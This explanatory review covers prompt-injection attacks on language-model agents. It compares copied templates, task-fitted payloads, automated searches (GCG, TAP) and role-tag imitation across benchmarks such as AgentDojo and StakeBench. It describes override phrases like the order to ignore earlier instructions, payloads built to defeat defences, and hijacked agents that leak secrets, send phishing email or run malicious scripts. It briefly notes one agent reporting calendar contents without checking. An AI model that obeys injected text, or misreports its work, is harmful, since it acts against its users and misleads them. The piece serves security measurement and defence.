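# How language-model agents respond to standard and bespoke prompt-injection attacks

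## Prompt injection, and what makes an attack standard or bespoke

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the one its user or developer gave it. The attack works on chatbots, but it can do more damage through an agent, which is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An agent reads a lot of text by strangers, and it can act on what it reads by sending a message, deleting a file or paying a bill.

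The payload is the text that the attacker plants. A standard attack reuses a published payload or template and changes only the attacker's request. A bespoke attack uses a payload that someone wrote or optimised for a particular task, model or defence. An agent can ignore nearly every standard attack in a test and still obey a bespoke one, so a security score means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack the test used.

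### How an attacker's text reaches the model

An agent works in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, breaks it into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may then fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model generates a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its parameters. Ordinary software executes the call. The software then adds the result, as text, to everything the model has already read, and the loop repeats.

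Suppose a user asks an agent to find out when the dentist can see them next week. The agent searches the inbox for messages about the dentist, the email tool returns three, and the agent opens the calendar based on their contents. Whoever wrote those emails has now added text to the model's input.

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes. Developers mark the parts with role tags, which label a stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the tags assign privilege, so the system prompt takes priority over the user's request, and the model should treat a tool's output as information rather than as instructions. But the tags are also tokens, and they work only as far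 as the model has learned to follow them.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database executes it. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the name separately, so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. David C (2025), of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing at that level separates instructions from data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find a comparable fix for prompt injection.

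### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to translate contained a command to ignore the original instructions. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were building products by joining their own instructions and untrusted text into one string. He hoped for an interface that would accept the instructions and the untrusted text separately. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current models.

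In those early cases the attacker typed into the application directly, so they are called direct injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named another kind, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the payload in a web page, an email or a code repository and waits for an application to retrieve it. They demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter, who typed nothing wrong, may never see that line.

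Willison (2024) distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection in a post quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. He defined jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the model's own safety filters, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. Without that combination, an attack is not prompt injection. Usage hasn't settled, though. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison complained that the US standards institute NIST had classified jailbreaking as direct injection, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when it impersonates a more privileged role.

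*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking and direct injection, where the user's own input is hostile, from indirect injection, where the user has a legitimate task and the agent encounters hostile text while working on it. This distinction matters for measurement because refusal has different consequences when the user is the victim rather than the attacker. Refusing a jailbreaker fails no legitimate user, but an agent that refuses to read an inbox fails the user who wanted help making a dentist's appointment.

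### From a copied phrase to a payload built against a defence

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent could resist an indirect injection. It may identify the text as coming from a tool and therefore having no authority, in which case the phrasing is irrelevant. Or it may match the text to attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar phrasing can get through. They argue that current defences rely on the matching. If they are right, how much a payload differs from anything in the model's training should strongly affect whether it succeeds.

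That distance can grow gradually. Suppose an attacker makes a harmless request for a fifteen-minute entry called "pineapple" in the calendar of the user who asked about the dentist. Only the text around the request changes from one version to the next.

The easiest attack is to copy the order to ignore earlier instructions, a phrase that has circulated since 2022, and add the pineapple request after it. A filter can catch that exact phrase, but David C warns against relying on such filters because there are endless ways to say the same thing.

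A template is a more systematic version, a published wrapper with a slot for whatever the attacker wants. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on a defence, uses several in its tests. One appends the request to the document, another adds line breaks to suggest that the document has ended, another includes the common order to ignore what came before, and another falsely says that the user's task is already complete. Each comes in three phrasings. The attacker can put the pineapple request into any of them without knowing anything about dentists.

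To fit the payload to the task, the attacker has to know or guess what the user asked for. The pineapple entry might now appear in a message from the dental practice as one more step in arranging the visit. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) uses four framings of this sort: a colleague's handoff note, a requirement from an outside authority, a system notice about a pending step, and a continuation of the work in progress. It also includes a fixed template as the standard baseline. A program assembles each starting payload from parts, without a person or language model composing it, so fitting an attack to a task can take little effort. Such a payload is close to a template with more slots, and it counts as bespoke only because the slots hold details of the user's task as well as the attacker's request.

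To fit a payload to a model, an attacker tries different wordings on it and keeps the ones that work. With access to the model's weights, the attacker can compute which token changes make the wanted output more likely and apply them repeatedly, which often produces text that is meaningless to a human reader. Without the weights, the attacker can evolve or sample variants and learn from the model's replies. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 14 optimise their payloads in one of these ways and 16 rely on handmade templates. They found that defences and benchmarks still test mainly against templates and similar hand-designed attacks.

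Last, the attacker can tailor the payload to a specific defence. One simple defence repeats the user's request after every tool result, so that the most recent instruction is always the genuine one. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, found that this worked reasonably well against their own fixed attack, but doubted that it would work against an attacker who knew about it, because a payload can tell the agent to disregard whatever comes next. The pineapple request would then include a clause telling the agent to ignore the repeated request, and that clause would serve no purpose against an agent without the defence.

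An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it based on how the target responded or how its defence works. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) describes a search that starts with a fixed injection, makes up to 64 attempts on each task, and stops when an automatic check confirms that one has worked.

### What "bespoke" can hide

An attack can be fitted closely to a model and hardly at all to the individual task, so these degrees do not form a ladder in which each includes the ones below it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks of this kind. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute wrote them by hand against an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on a random sample of office tasks, and the attacks also worked on office tasks they had held back and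 on travel, messaging and banking tasks. The reverse case is a payload that a program assembles around a dentist's appointment without querying the target model, which is fitted to the task but not to the model.

Labels can also mislead. The main attack of Debenedetti and colleagues is a generic template that tells the agent to do another task first. Most later work treats it as a standard attack, although it is slightly tailored because it addresses both the model and the user by name. Using the correct names barely raised the success rate against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 (47.7%, compared with 45.8% with no names), while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. The same paper calls one of its attacks adaptive because it picks the best of four phrasings for each task, but all four are fixed strings that the attacker doesn't rewrite.

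When a study reports that bespoke attacks did better, the payloads may have differed in what they were fitted to, who or what wrote them, how much the attacker knew, or how many tries the attacker had. The search in *BrowseSafe++* changes several of these at once, since it revises the wording for one task and one model, with feedback, over dozens of attempts. This realistically represents a determined attacker, but it is a poor way to find out which advantage made the attacks more effective.

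### AgentDojo, the common test bed

Many of the statistics in this field come from AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four environments: an office workspace (with email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The agent has 74 tools for reading and changing them.

Each test case pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In the banking environment, for example, the user may ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send money to another account. The payload is placed somewhere the agent will look while doing the user's task. The designers combined every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so the workspace's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks make 240 cases, and the four environments together make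 629. The collection has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each run, a small program inspects the environment to check, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because a payload that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The check is strict, which sometimes makes the agent look more secure than it is. One travel case requires the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal details. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, which counted as a failed attack.

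AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it. Wang and colleagues see its main weakness, shared with other benchmarks, as the fact that the user's prompt nearly always specifies the whole task. Real users also say things like "follow the steps in this file", and then the agent has to take direction from what it reads (which is one reason people dispute whether an injection is simply an instruction in data). A defence that discards every instruction it finds in a document therefore looks better on AgentDojo than it would in real use. For this reason, *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful.

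### Attack success rate and utility

AgentDojo's two main measures, attack success rate and utility, have become the usual ones. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In AgentDojo, an attempt is one run of one test case. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Researchers measure it both without an attack (benign utility) and with one (utility under attack). Under attack, a case counts toward utility only if the agent completes the user's task without also doing what the attacker wanted.

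Neither attack success rate nor utility under attack means much alone. For example, pairing ten user tasks with two injection tasks gives 20 cases. If an agent completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one in 15 cases, obeys the attacker in 2 and does neither in the other 3, its attack success rate is 10% (2/20) and its utility under attack is 75% (15/20). An agent that does nothing scores 0% on both, so a ranking by attack success rate alone would place it above the first agent.

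An agent can also seem secure because it falls for an injection but isn't capable enough to carry it out. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suspected that attacks on weak models often failed for this reason. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that AgentDojo allows a partial check, in which researchers give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request and see whether it can complete it.

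A model's output varies from run to run, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by sending the same payload again. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 25 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five injection tasks, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some cases must have resisted repeated attempts. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore recommends reporting every success rate with its attempt budget. Comparing a fixed string after one try with a bespoke attack after 64 tries mixes the effect of tailoring with the effect of repetition. To separate them, a study would have to try the fixed string 64 times too.

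## Tests with fixed, published attacks

Two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, supplied many of the fixed payloads that researchers still use. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues' main template hijacked GPT-4o in a little under half of the test cases. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, and Rashidi (2026) reports in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* that GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of them.

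The same kinds of attack still work very well on small open-weight models. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine of these models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in a modified version of AgentDojo's banking environment. They paired 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals to make 144 cases, and ran each case with four types of attack: a plain request inserted into a tool's output, the old order to ignore earlier instructions, payloads modelled on InjecAgent's, and payloads disguised to get past filters. Each run of a case counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the payload led the agent to call the tool the attacker wanted.

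All nine models followed the injected instructions in most runs. Llama 3 8B, GLM-4 9B and Gemma 3 12B did so in all 576 runs, and Qwen3 14B, the most resistant, did so in 82%. Against Qwen3 14B, the InjecAgent payloads were the least effective, at 68%, and the disguised ones the most, at 93%. The 68% is nearly three times GPT-4's original rate, but the tasks, the software and the definition of success all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that models have become more vulnerable.

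Zhu and colleagues also tried six simple defences, and none of them lowered Qwen3 14B's rate. Repeating the user's request after each tool result, which had worked reasonably well in the original AgentDojo tests, left it at 83%. Marking outside text so that the model could distinguish it raised the rate to 89%. The researchers suspect that some defences raise the rate by distracting the model. A rise of one point could easily be chance, but a rise of seven points is less likely to be.

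### Model family and size

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models and found no clear relation between size and vulnerability. The models whose size is public ranged from 8 to 685 billion parameters. The agent could search a company's internal documents and fetch web pages. The user asked it to summarise a blog post, and hidden text in the post told it to look up a confidential detail about a project and send it to the attacker's server. The researchers started with 89 attack templates and made 11 altered versions of each, for instance by rephrasing, translating or encoding it. They tried every original and altered version once on each model, for a total of 1,068 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if the confidential detail reached the server.

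xAI's Grok 4 gave the secret away in 72% of attempts. The next two models, Mercury and Qwen3 235B, did so in 29% and 28%, and most of the rest in under 10%. Six models never did, among them Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Rall and colleagues observe that models from the same developer tend to score alike, and they credit OpenAI's low rates to training that ranks instructions by their source. xAI doesn't fit this pattern, since its two other models in the test both scored under 10%.

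Several of the most successful templates had been public since at least 2023. The best template worked unaltered on nearly a third of the models. On average, altering a template made it less effective.

Newer models were not reliably safer in this test. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the older Claude 3 Haiku (0% against 6%), but Llama 4 Scout did worse than Llama 3.3 70B (15% against 5%), and Qwen3 235B did much worse than Qwen2.5 72B (28% against 5%). The older Llama and Qwen models may have done better because they were less able to carry out the attacker's task, as Debenedetti and colleagues suspected of weaker models in 2024.

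Tests published since then cover slightly newer models and still show a gap between models. Rashidi's attacks never hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, followed the planted instructions in 42% to 53% of runs on its shopping benchmark, StakeBench. A different team wrote the survey of 78 papers. Haiku 4.5 is the newest model in any of these tests, so the rates may not apply to the models on sale in autumn 2026.

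### Did the agent resist the payload, or never read it?

Haiku's perfect score comes from Rashidi's test of ReAct agents, which alternate written reasoning with tool calls, on 20 office scenarios. In each scenario, the agent could do the user's task by calling three tools in order, such as looking up a calendar, then a contact, then a note. Rashidi put the payload in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call and ran each combination once. The attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in an action the agent took.

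GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, obeyed in 12 of 20 runs when the payload came first. It obeyed in 4 runs when the payload came second, in 2 when it came third, and in none when it came later. Haiku obeyed in none of its 100 runs.

Haiku called no tools in 9 of its 20 runs with the payload in first place, so it never saw the payload in those runs. In one of them, it told the user which meetings were in the calendar without opening it.

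Rashidi concludes from this that Haiku's rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if the task required it to use tools. The study's results are evidence against that prediction. In the other 11 runs, Haiku called a tool and so probably read the payload, but it never obeyed. GPT-4o-mini obeyed two thirds of the first-place payloads it read, and a model that obeyed at that rate would have almost no chance of obeying none in 11 runs. But 11 runs is a very small sample. Even a model that obeyed one payload in five would obey none in 11 runs about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹).

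Position also matters mostly because it affects whether the agent reads the payload. GPT-4o-mini often answered the user after a single tool call, so it reached payloads in the second and third positions in only 7 of 20 runs for each position. No scenario needed a fourth or fifth call, so the zeros at those positions come mostly from agents that had already finished.

Rashidi calls position the dominant factor, ahead of wording, which fairly describes the overall success rate. In the runs where GPT-4o-mini read the payload, it obeyed 12 of 18 times at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. An agent well into its task may be harder to divert, but the decline may also be chance, since there were only seven such runs at each of the later positions.

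On StakeBench, Wang and colleagues gave a browser agent a task in an online shop where planted text pushed it to buy a particular product, and they varied only where the agent started. The attack succeeded in 79% of runs from the shop's front page and in 97% when the agent started at the planted text. The recorded runs suggest that agents starting further away sometimes failed before reaching the text. A better browser agent would reach it more often, so its measured vulnerability would rise even if it were no more likely to follow the text after reading it.

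An agent can also read a payload and be unable to act on it. When Rall and colleagues encoded their templates as binary digits, no model obeyed, which they attribute to the models being unable to decode them. Another encoding, Base64, also failed. They interpret this as a sign that models now detect it, but a model that couldn't decode the text would produce the same result. They also didn't check whether the six models that scored zero could have carried out the attacker's steps at a user's request. Claude Sonnet 4 presumably could, but this is less clear for Amazon's small Nova Micro.

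Low capability protects an agent only if the attacker wants something difficult, because a model that fails at users' tasks may still be able to make one tool call. In Zhu and colleagues' bank test, Llama 3 8B completed only 31% of the users' tasks but called the attacker's tool every time.

### Where the payload sits and how it is worded

GPT-4o-mini looked far more secure in a much larger test. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 applications, 185 attacker tasks and 21 fixed attack strings into 143,745 queries. A language model judged an attempt successful if the reply addressed the attacker's task without refusing it. The average success rate was 17% against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-mini.

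These applications had no tools, so the results concern models that write replies, not agents that act. A more important reason for the gap between 17% here and 60% in Rashidi's test is that more than half of the attacker tasks (99 of 185) asked for something that breaks the model's usage policy, such as help with fraud or violence. Models are trained to refuse those requests whoever makes them. GPT-5-mini carried out 10% of these tasks, against 43% of the harmless ones. This training lowers the average attack success rate but has little to do with injection. An attacker who wants an agent to forward an email or add a calendar entry doesn't need to ask for anything that looks forbidden.

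Cui and colleagues found that simple strings succeeded more often than complex ones, at 32% against 22% on GPT-5-mini. The simple strings include the bare request and the order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the complex ones are role-play stories, emotional appeals and similar tricks from an online hacking game and a public dataset. Other people wrote these complex strings for other targets, and nobody adapted them to the 37 applications, so the result doesn't show that an attacker gains nothing by putting in effort. One string in the set, which a program had optimised using a model's weights, ranked around the middle on the two open models. The researchers point out that the attacker in their setup can't see the application's full input and so can't optimise against it.

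The two studies' results on wording seem to conflict. Rashidi's original payloads were disguised as urgent system or compliance orders, and GPT-4o-mini's rate with them was 60%. The rate was 25% with a plain note, 55% with a friendly suggestion, and 75% with a claim that the agent was now in a different operating mode. With 20 runs per version, none of these differences from the original is statistically significant at the usual threshold, although the plain note comes close (p = 0.054). In the test by Cui and colleagues, on the same model, the bare request worked best of all the strings.

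The placement of the planted text is a likely explanation. Cui and colleagues passed it to the model together with the user's request, so the model could mistake a bare request for something else the user wanted. Rashidi's payloads arrived in a tool's output, where the agent has no obvious reason to follow a request and apparent authority may give it one.

StakeBench compares the two placements more directly. It tests GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each inside two browser agents, on 264 cases made by filling in 22 templates for 12 kinds of product. Wang and colleagues ran each case three times per combination of agent and model. Payloads succeeded in 79% to 92% of runs when they were in the user's own input, and in 42% to 68% when they were in reviews and other shop content.

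The indirect figure is more worrying than the direct one. An agent is supposed to do what its user's message tells it to do, so a large part of the 79% to 92% in the direct case is ordinary obedience, and the researchers use that figure only as a reference point.

### How close the attacker's request is to the task

The indirect attacks on StakeBench worked much better when the attacker's goal was similar to the user's. If the planted text promoted another product of the kind the user was shopping for, it succeeded in 71% of runs with one browser agent and 79% with the other. If it promoted a product from a different category, the success rate fell to about 30% with both. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%.

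This probably accounts for much of the gap between GPT-5's 42% to 53% on StakeBench and GPT-5-nano's zero in the test by Rall and colleagues. Sending a company secret to an unknown server has nothing to do with summarising a blog post, whereas a shopping agent routinely chooses one brand of cola over another. The models also differ in size, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. Rashidi noticed a similar pattern in the office scenarios. Payloads often succeeded when the agent was already reading a financial report and the planted text told it to submit that report to a regulator, while a hidden copy of a thank-you email never worked.

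The rest of the page can also affect whether an agent obeys planted text. In one StakeBench test, the planted text was part of a hostile product review. GPT-5 obeyed it in 56% of runs when the star rating was also bad, and in 19% when the rating was good. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed in about 85% of runs either way. GPT-5 therefore seems to have weighed the review against other information on the page, which is sensible but different from recognising that it shouldn't take instructions from a review.

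StakeBench doesn't fit neatly into the category of standard attacks. Its payloads are fixed and build on known patterns, but the researchers wrote them for online shops, tried them out on working agents and reworded them with help from a language model. Although nobody revised the payloads for a particular model during the test, they fit their setting far better than a string copied from a list would.

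Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Zhu and colleagues count any call to the attacker's tool as a success, which is less strict than AgentDojo's own check of the outcome. If they had required the money to arrive in the right account, some of their 100% scores might have been lower. Rall and colleagues require a whole chain of steps to work and tried each version only once, and both choices lower their rates.

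### What a low score can show

When a model has a low attack success rate on a fixed set, and the agent demonstrably read the payloads and could have acted on them, the result shows that those payloads fail on that model in that software. This is useful because copying a published attack is the easiest thing an attacker can do. The result doesn't show that the agent would ignore a payload that is worded differently or asks for something closer to the user's task.

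Another problem with public payloads is that they may have been in the model's training data. Developers can collect them and train the model to ignore them, or the model may learn them from the many web pages that discuss them. Either way, the model could end up matching familiar phrases, which Ye and colleagues argue current defences do.

Some of Cui and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. The order to ignore earlier instructions was the most effective of their 21 strings against Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, but ranked only around the middle against GPT-5-mini. The bare request, which contains no telltale phrase, ranked near the top against both. One would expect this pattern if developers had trained their newer models to resist the famous phrase, and Cui and colleagues suggest that safety training already covers many of the complex prompts. But they didn't test this explanation,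 and the two models differ in many other ways. Neither they nor the other researchers checked what was in the training data.

Publishing a payload doesn't by itself stop it from working, since templates from 2023 still worked on a good share of the models that Rall and colleagues tested in 2025. GPT-5 came out ten months before the StakeBench paper, so its training data is unlikely to have included the exact wording of that paper's payloads, and it obeyed them about half the time. That might be because the payloads were new or because they suited a shopping task, and a test with one fixed set of payloads can't separate these explanations.

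High attack success rates are easier to interpret than low ones. If an agent obeys text that has been on the internet for years, as Grok 4 did, an attacker needs no skill to hijack it, whatever later tests with cleverer payloads show.

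## Experiments that change only the attack

To measure how much the attack matters, researchers keep the agent, tasks and scoring the same and change only the payload. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did this in January 2025 with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The model is old now, so the attack success rates against it are a poor guide to current agents, but the difference in success rates between attacks is still informative.

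The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted published attacks much better than the previous version had, and it was one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. In AgentDojo's office workspace, the best existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. The best attack that the two institutes wrote for it succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks.

Holding tasks back rules out that the team had merely tuned a payload to particular test cases. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker didn't need to know much about the user's task to do far better than the published attacks. It is less clear how much the new attacks depended on the model, because CAISI tested them only on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They may have been better attacks in general that would have worked on other models of the time.

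CAISI added three kinds of harmful goal to AgentDojo's own, and the agent frequently complied with all three. The goals were to get the agent to download and run a program on the user's computer, to send large amounts of the user's data to a stranger, and to send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet.

### Repeating the same payload

Across five attacker goals, CAISI's average success rate rose only from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt in every case had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail only about seven times in ten billion (0.43²⁵). In the test, all 25 failed about a fifth of the time, so the chance of success must have differed greatly between cases.

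Both averages would fit if the attack never worked in 20% of cases and worked 71% of the time in the rest (0.57/0.80), though many other mixtures would fit too. If the attempts are independent, any mixture that fits must include at least 14% of cases in which the attack had less than a 10% chance of working per attempt. This is because an attack with at least a 10% chance per attempt fails 25 times in a row no more than 7% of the time (0.9²⁵), yet all 25 attempts failed in a fifth of the cases.

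These differences aren't surprising given the five goals. One required the agent only to send an innocuous email, while another required it to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and send the user a ransom demand. CAISI found a low success rate for this theft and a high one for downloading and running a malicious script, which takes few steps but lets the attacker do almost anything afterwards. The 57% average depends on this mix of goals and doesn't show that one of the most dangerous was also one of the easier ones.

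Repetition helps an attacker whose payload already works some of the time. If the payload almost never works, the attacker needs a different one.

### Persistence or adaptation

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested attackers that could change the payload between attempts. It set Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another in 21 scenarios, with each model both attacking and defending. Each pairing fought five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds per battle, and before each new attempt it saw the defender's earlier replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender began every round with no memory of the earlier ones.

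In 11 of the scenarios, the attacker controls something the defender reads, such as a vendor's email, an invoice or part of a meeting transcript. In most of the others, the attacker tries to extract confidential information. A program checks the defender's reply for a forbidden output, such as an approval it shouldn't have given. An attack can therefore succeed without a completed action. In this respect, the test is more like the one by Cui and colleagues, in which models only wrote replies, than like AgentDojo.

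In the first round, the attackers won none of 315 battles against Opus, none of 315 against GPT-5.4, and three of 315 against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, they won 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4, and 16.8% against Gemini.

A conference abstract for the same work gives slightly higher rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%. The lower figures appear to be more recent, because the version that contains them also covers follow-up experiments from July 2026. The lower figures correspond to 108 wins, compared with 121 in the abstract. Thirteen battles ended early on events that the final scoring rules don't count as wins, so rescoring probably explains the whole 13-win difference.

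The rise over 15 rounds doesn't by itself show that the attackers learned anything, because repeated attempts without adaptation could produce a similar rise. An attack with a 1% chance of success, repeated independently 15 times, succeeds at least once about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵). The first-round success rate against Gemini was almost exactly 1%. Against the other two models it was zero, but zero wins in 315 battles is compatible with a true chance of about 1%.

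The attackers won 3 battles in the first round and 32 in the next two. The pace then slowed, with 13 wins in rounds four and five, 37 in the next five rounds and 23 in the last five. The jump after the first reply shows that the chance of winning was not the same in every round. But an attacker with many rounds left may use the first to see how the defender responds, so its opening attack may not be the best it could write.

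A control experiment tests persistence more directly. In three of the scenarios, with two attackers and two defenders, the researchers ran 36 battles with the normal attacker and 36 with a blind one that couldn't see its earlier attempts or the replies. Each battle had 15 rounds. The normal attackers won 13 battles and the blind ones won none. If each of the 540 blind attempts had a 1% chance of success, the probability that all would fail would be about 0.4% (0.99⁵⁴⁰). The scenarios weren't especially hard, since attackers had won 26% of the main battles in them. Repeated attempts without feedback therefore explain little of the attackers' success in these scenarios.

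The control doesn't show how much the attackers learned from the replies, though. A model that can't see its own earlier attempts may write nearly the same thing 15 times, so the blind attackers may have lacked variety as well as feedback. Separating the two effects would have required an attacker that saw its own attempts but not the replies. The attackers also differed in how well they used the history, with Opus winning 11 of the 13 battles and GPT-5.4 winning two.

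The researchers also replayed 62 successful attacks word for word, including the earlier attempts that led up to each winning one. The attacks worked again on the models they had originally beaten in 125 of 186 replays (67%), although they could no longer adapt. The replays would have succeeded much less often if the original wins had been lucky results from attempts that rarely work. More than half of the attacks came from battles against Gemini, the weakest defender, so the 67% is not a general estimate of how often winning attacks work again.

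Outside the laboratory, someone who plants text in a web page rarely sees the agent's reply, let alone feedback from a scoring program. But anyone who can run the same model can adapt the payload in private and plant only the finished version, which the replays suggest would often still work.

Some features of the test favour the attacker. When the defender could remember earlier rounds, Opus's success rate as the attacker in three scenarios fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17 of 54. The scoring is also generous to the attacker in two scenarios, which account for 47 of the 108 wins. In one, a support assistant loses if a forbidden referral code appears in any reply it drafts, even a reply to the attacker. In the other, a code reviewer loses if it approves the attacker's submission, but in 11 of these wins the attacker may have repaired the code first. Excluding those 11 lowers the overall success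 rate from 11% to 10%. A broader check that counts every appearance of a protected string raises it from 11% to 16%.

One defense still stopped some attacks after fifteen rounds of adaptation. The researchers added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text. In two scenarios where the attacks relied on invented authority, Opus's wins fell from 23 of 90 battles to none. In another scenario, where the defender had a previous user's password in its context, Opus won 18 of 45 battles with or without the paragraph.

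### Automatic search

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* uses 80 AgentDojo test cases, 20 from each environment, to compare two programs that search for payloads. GCG uses the target model's weights to choose replacement tokens and surrounds the attacker's request with text that looks like noise. TAP needs only the target's responses. It has one language model write payloads and revise the most promising ones, while another model scores how close each came to working.

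The design separates the effect of tailoring an attack from the effect of repeating it better than most designs do. The researchers repeated each search four times, ran every finished payload six times, and counted each run of a finished payload as one attempt. Tries made during a search weren't counted, so they can't inflate the success rate.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the attacker's bare request worked in about 25% of Slack runs, 20% of banking runs, and almost no workspace or travel runs, for an average of roughly 11%. Tailoring the attack with GCG raised the average to about 24%. Tailoring it with TAP raised it to about 45%, roughly four times the rate of the bare request, and none of that increase came from extra tries.

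The 20% for banking is far below the 82% or more that Zhu and colleagues measured for small models in a modified version of the same environment. The models and payloads differ, but much of the gap may come from Zhu and colleagues' looser scoring.

Access to the weights didn't help here, though one would expect it to. A version of GCG that proposed token changes at random did at least as well as the version guided by the weights, at about 33% against 25% on two of the environments. The researchers suspect that small token changes affect the agent too erratically for the weights to be a useful guide, at least with a reasonable amount of computing. A better optimiser or more computing might change that. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per search on a single case, against 1.5 hours for GCG.

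GPT-5 was much harder to hijack. TAP's payloads succeeded in just under 5% of runs. The researchers couldn't run GCG on GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release its weights, so they reused GCG payloads from the open models, and those succeeded in under 1% of runs.

### Fitting the payload to the model

An attacker can also fit a payload to a model without search. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared plain payloads with payloads that made the same request but imitated the target model's role tags, so that the planted text resembled a message from the developer or the user. It also tested placing the request inside an invented conversation in which an assistant agrees to carry it out. The table gives average success rates for six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025.

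| Payload | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Request in plain text | 5% | 15% |
| Request in the model's own format | 32% | 46% |
| Invented conversation in plain text | 20% | 8% |
| Invented conversation in the model's own format | 39% | 52% |

The format made a large difference on both benchmarks, whether the attack used the bare request or an invented conversation. The invented conversation helped less consistently. In plain text, it did better than the bare request on AgentDojo but worse on InjecAgent, even though a language model had written a separate conversation for each of the attacker's requests.

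The effect was far larger than average for some models. GLM-4.5 followed none of InjecAgent's requests when they were written in plain text and 57% when they were written in its own format. On AgentDojo, the rate for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.3% to 51%. A developer who tested either model only with plain-text payloads would have concluded that it was almost immune.

An attack can also disrupt the user's work even when its success rate is low. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b completed about 67% of the users' tasks without an attack and about 20% with the plain payloads present, although it almost never did what the attacker wanted. Chang and colleagues found that the planted text set off extra tool calls that ended many runs too early, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working.

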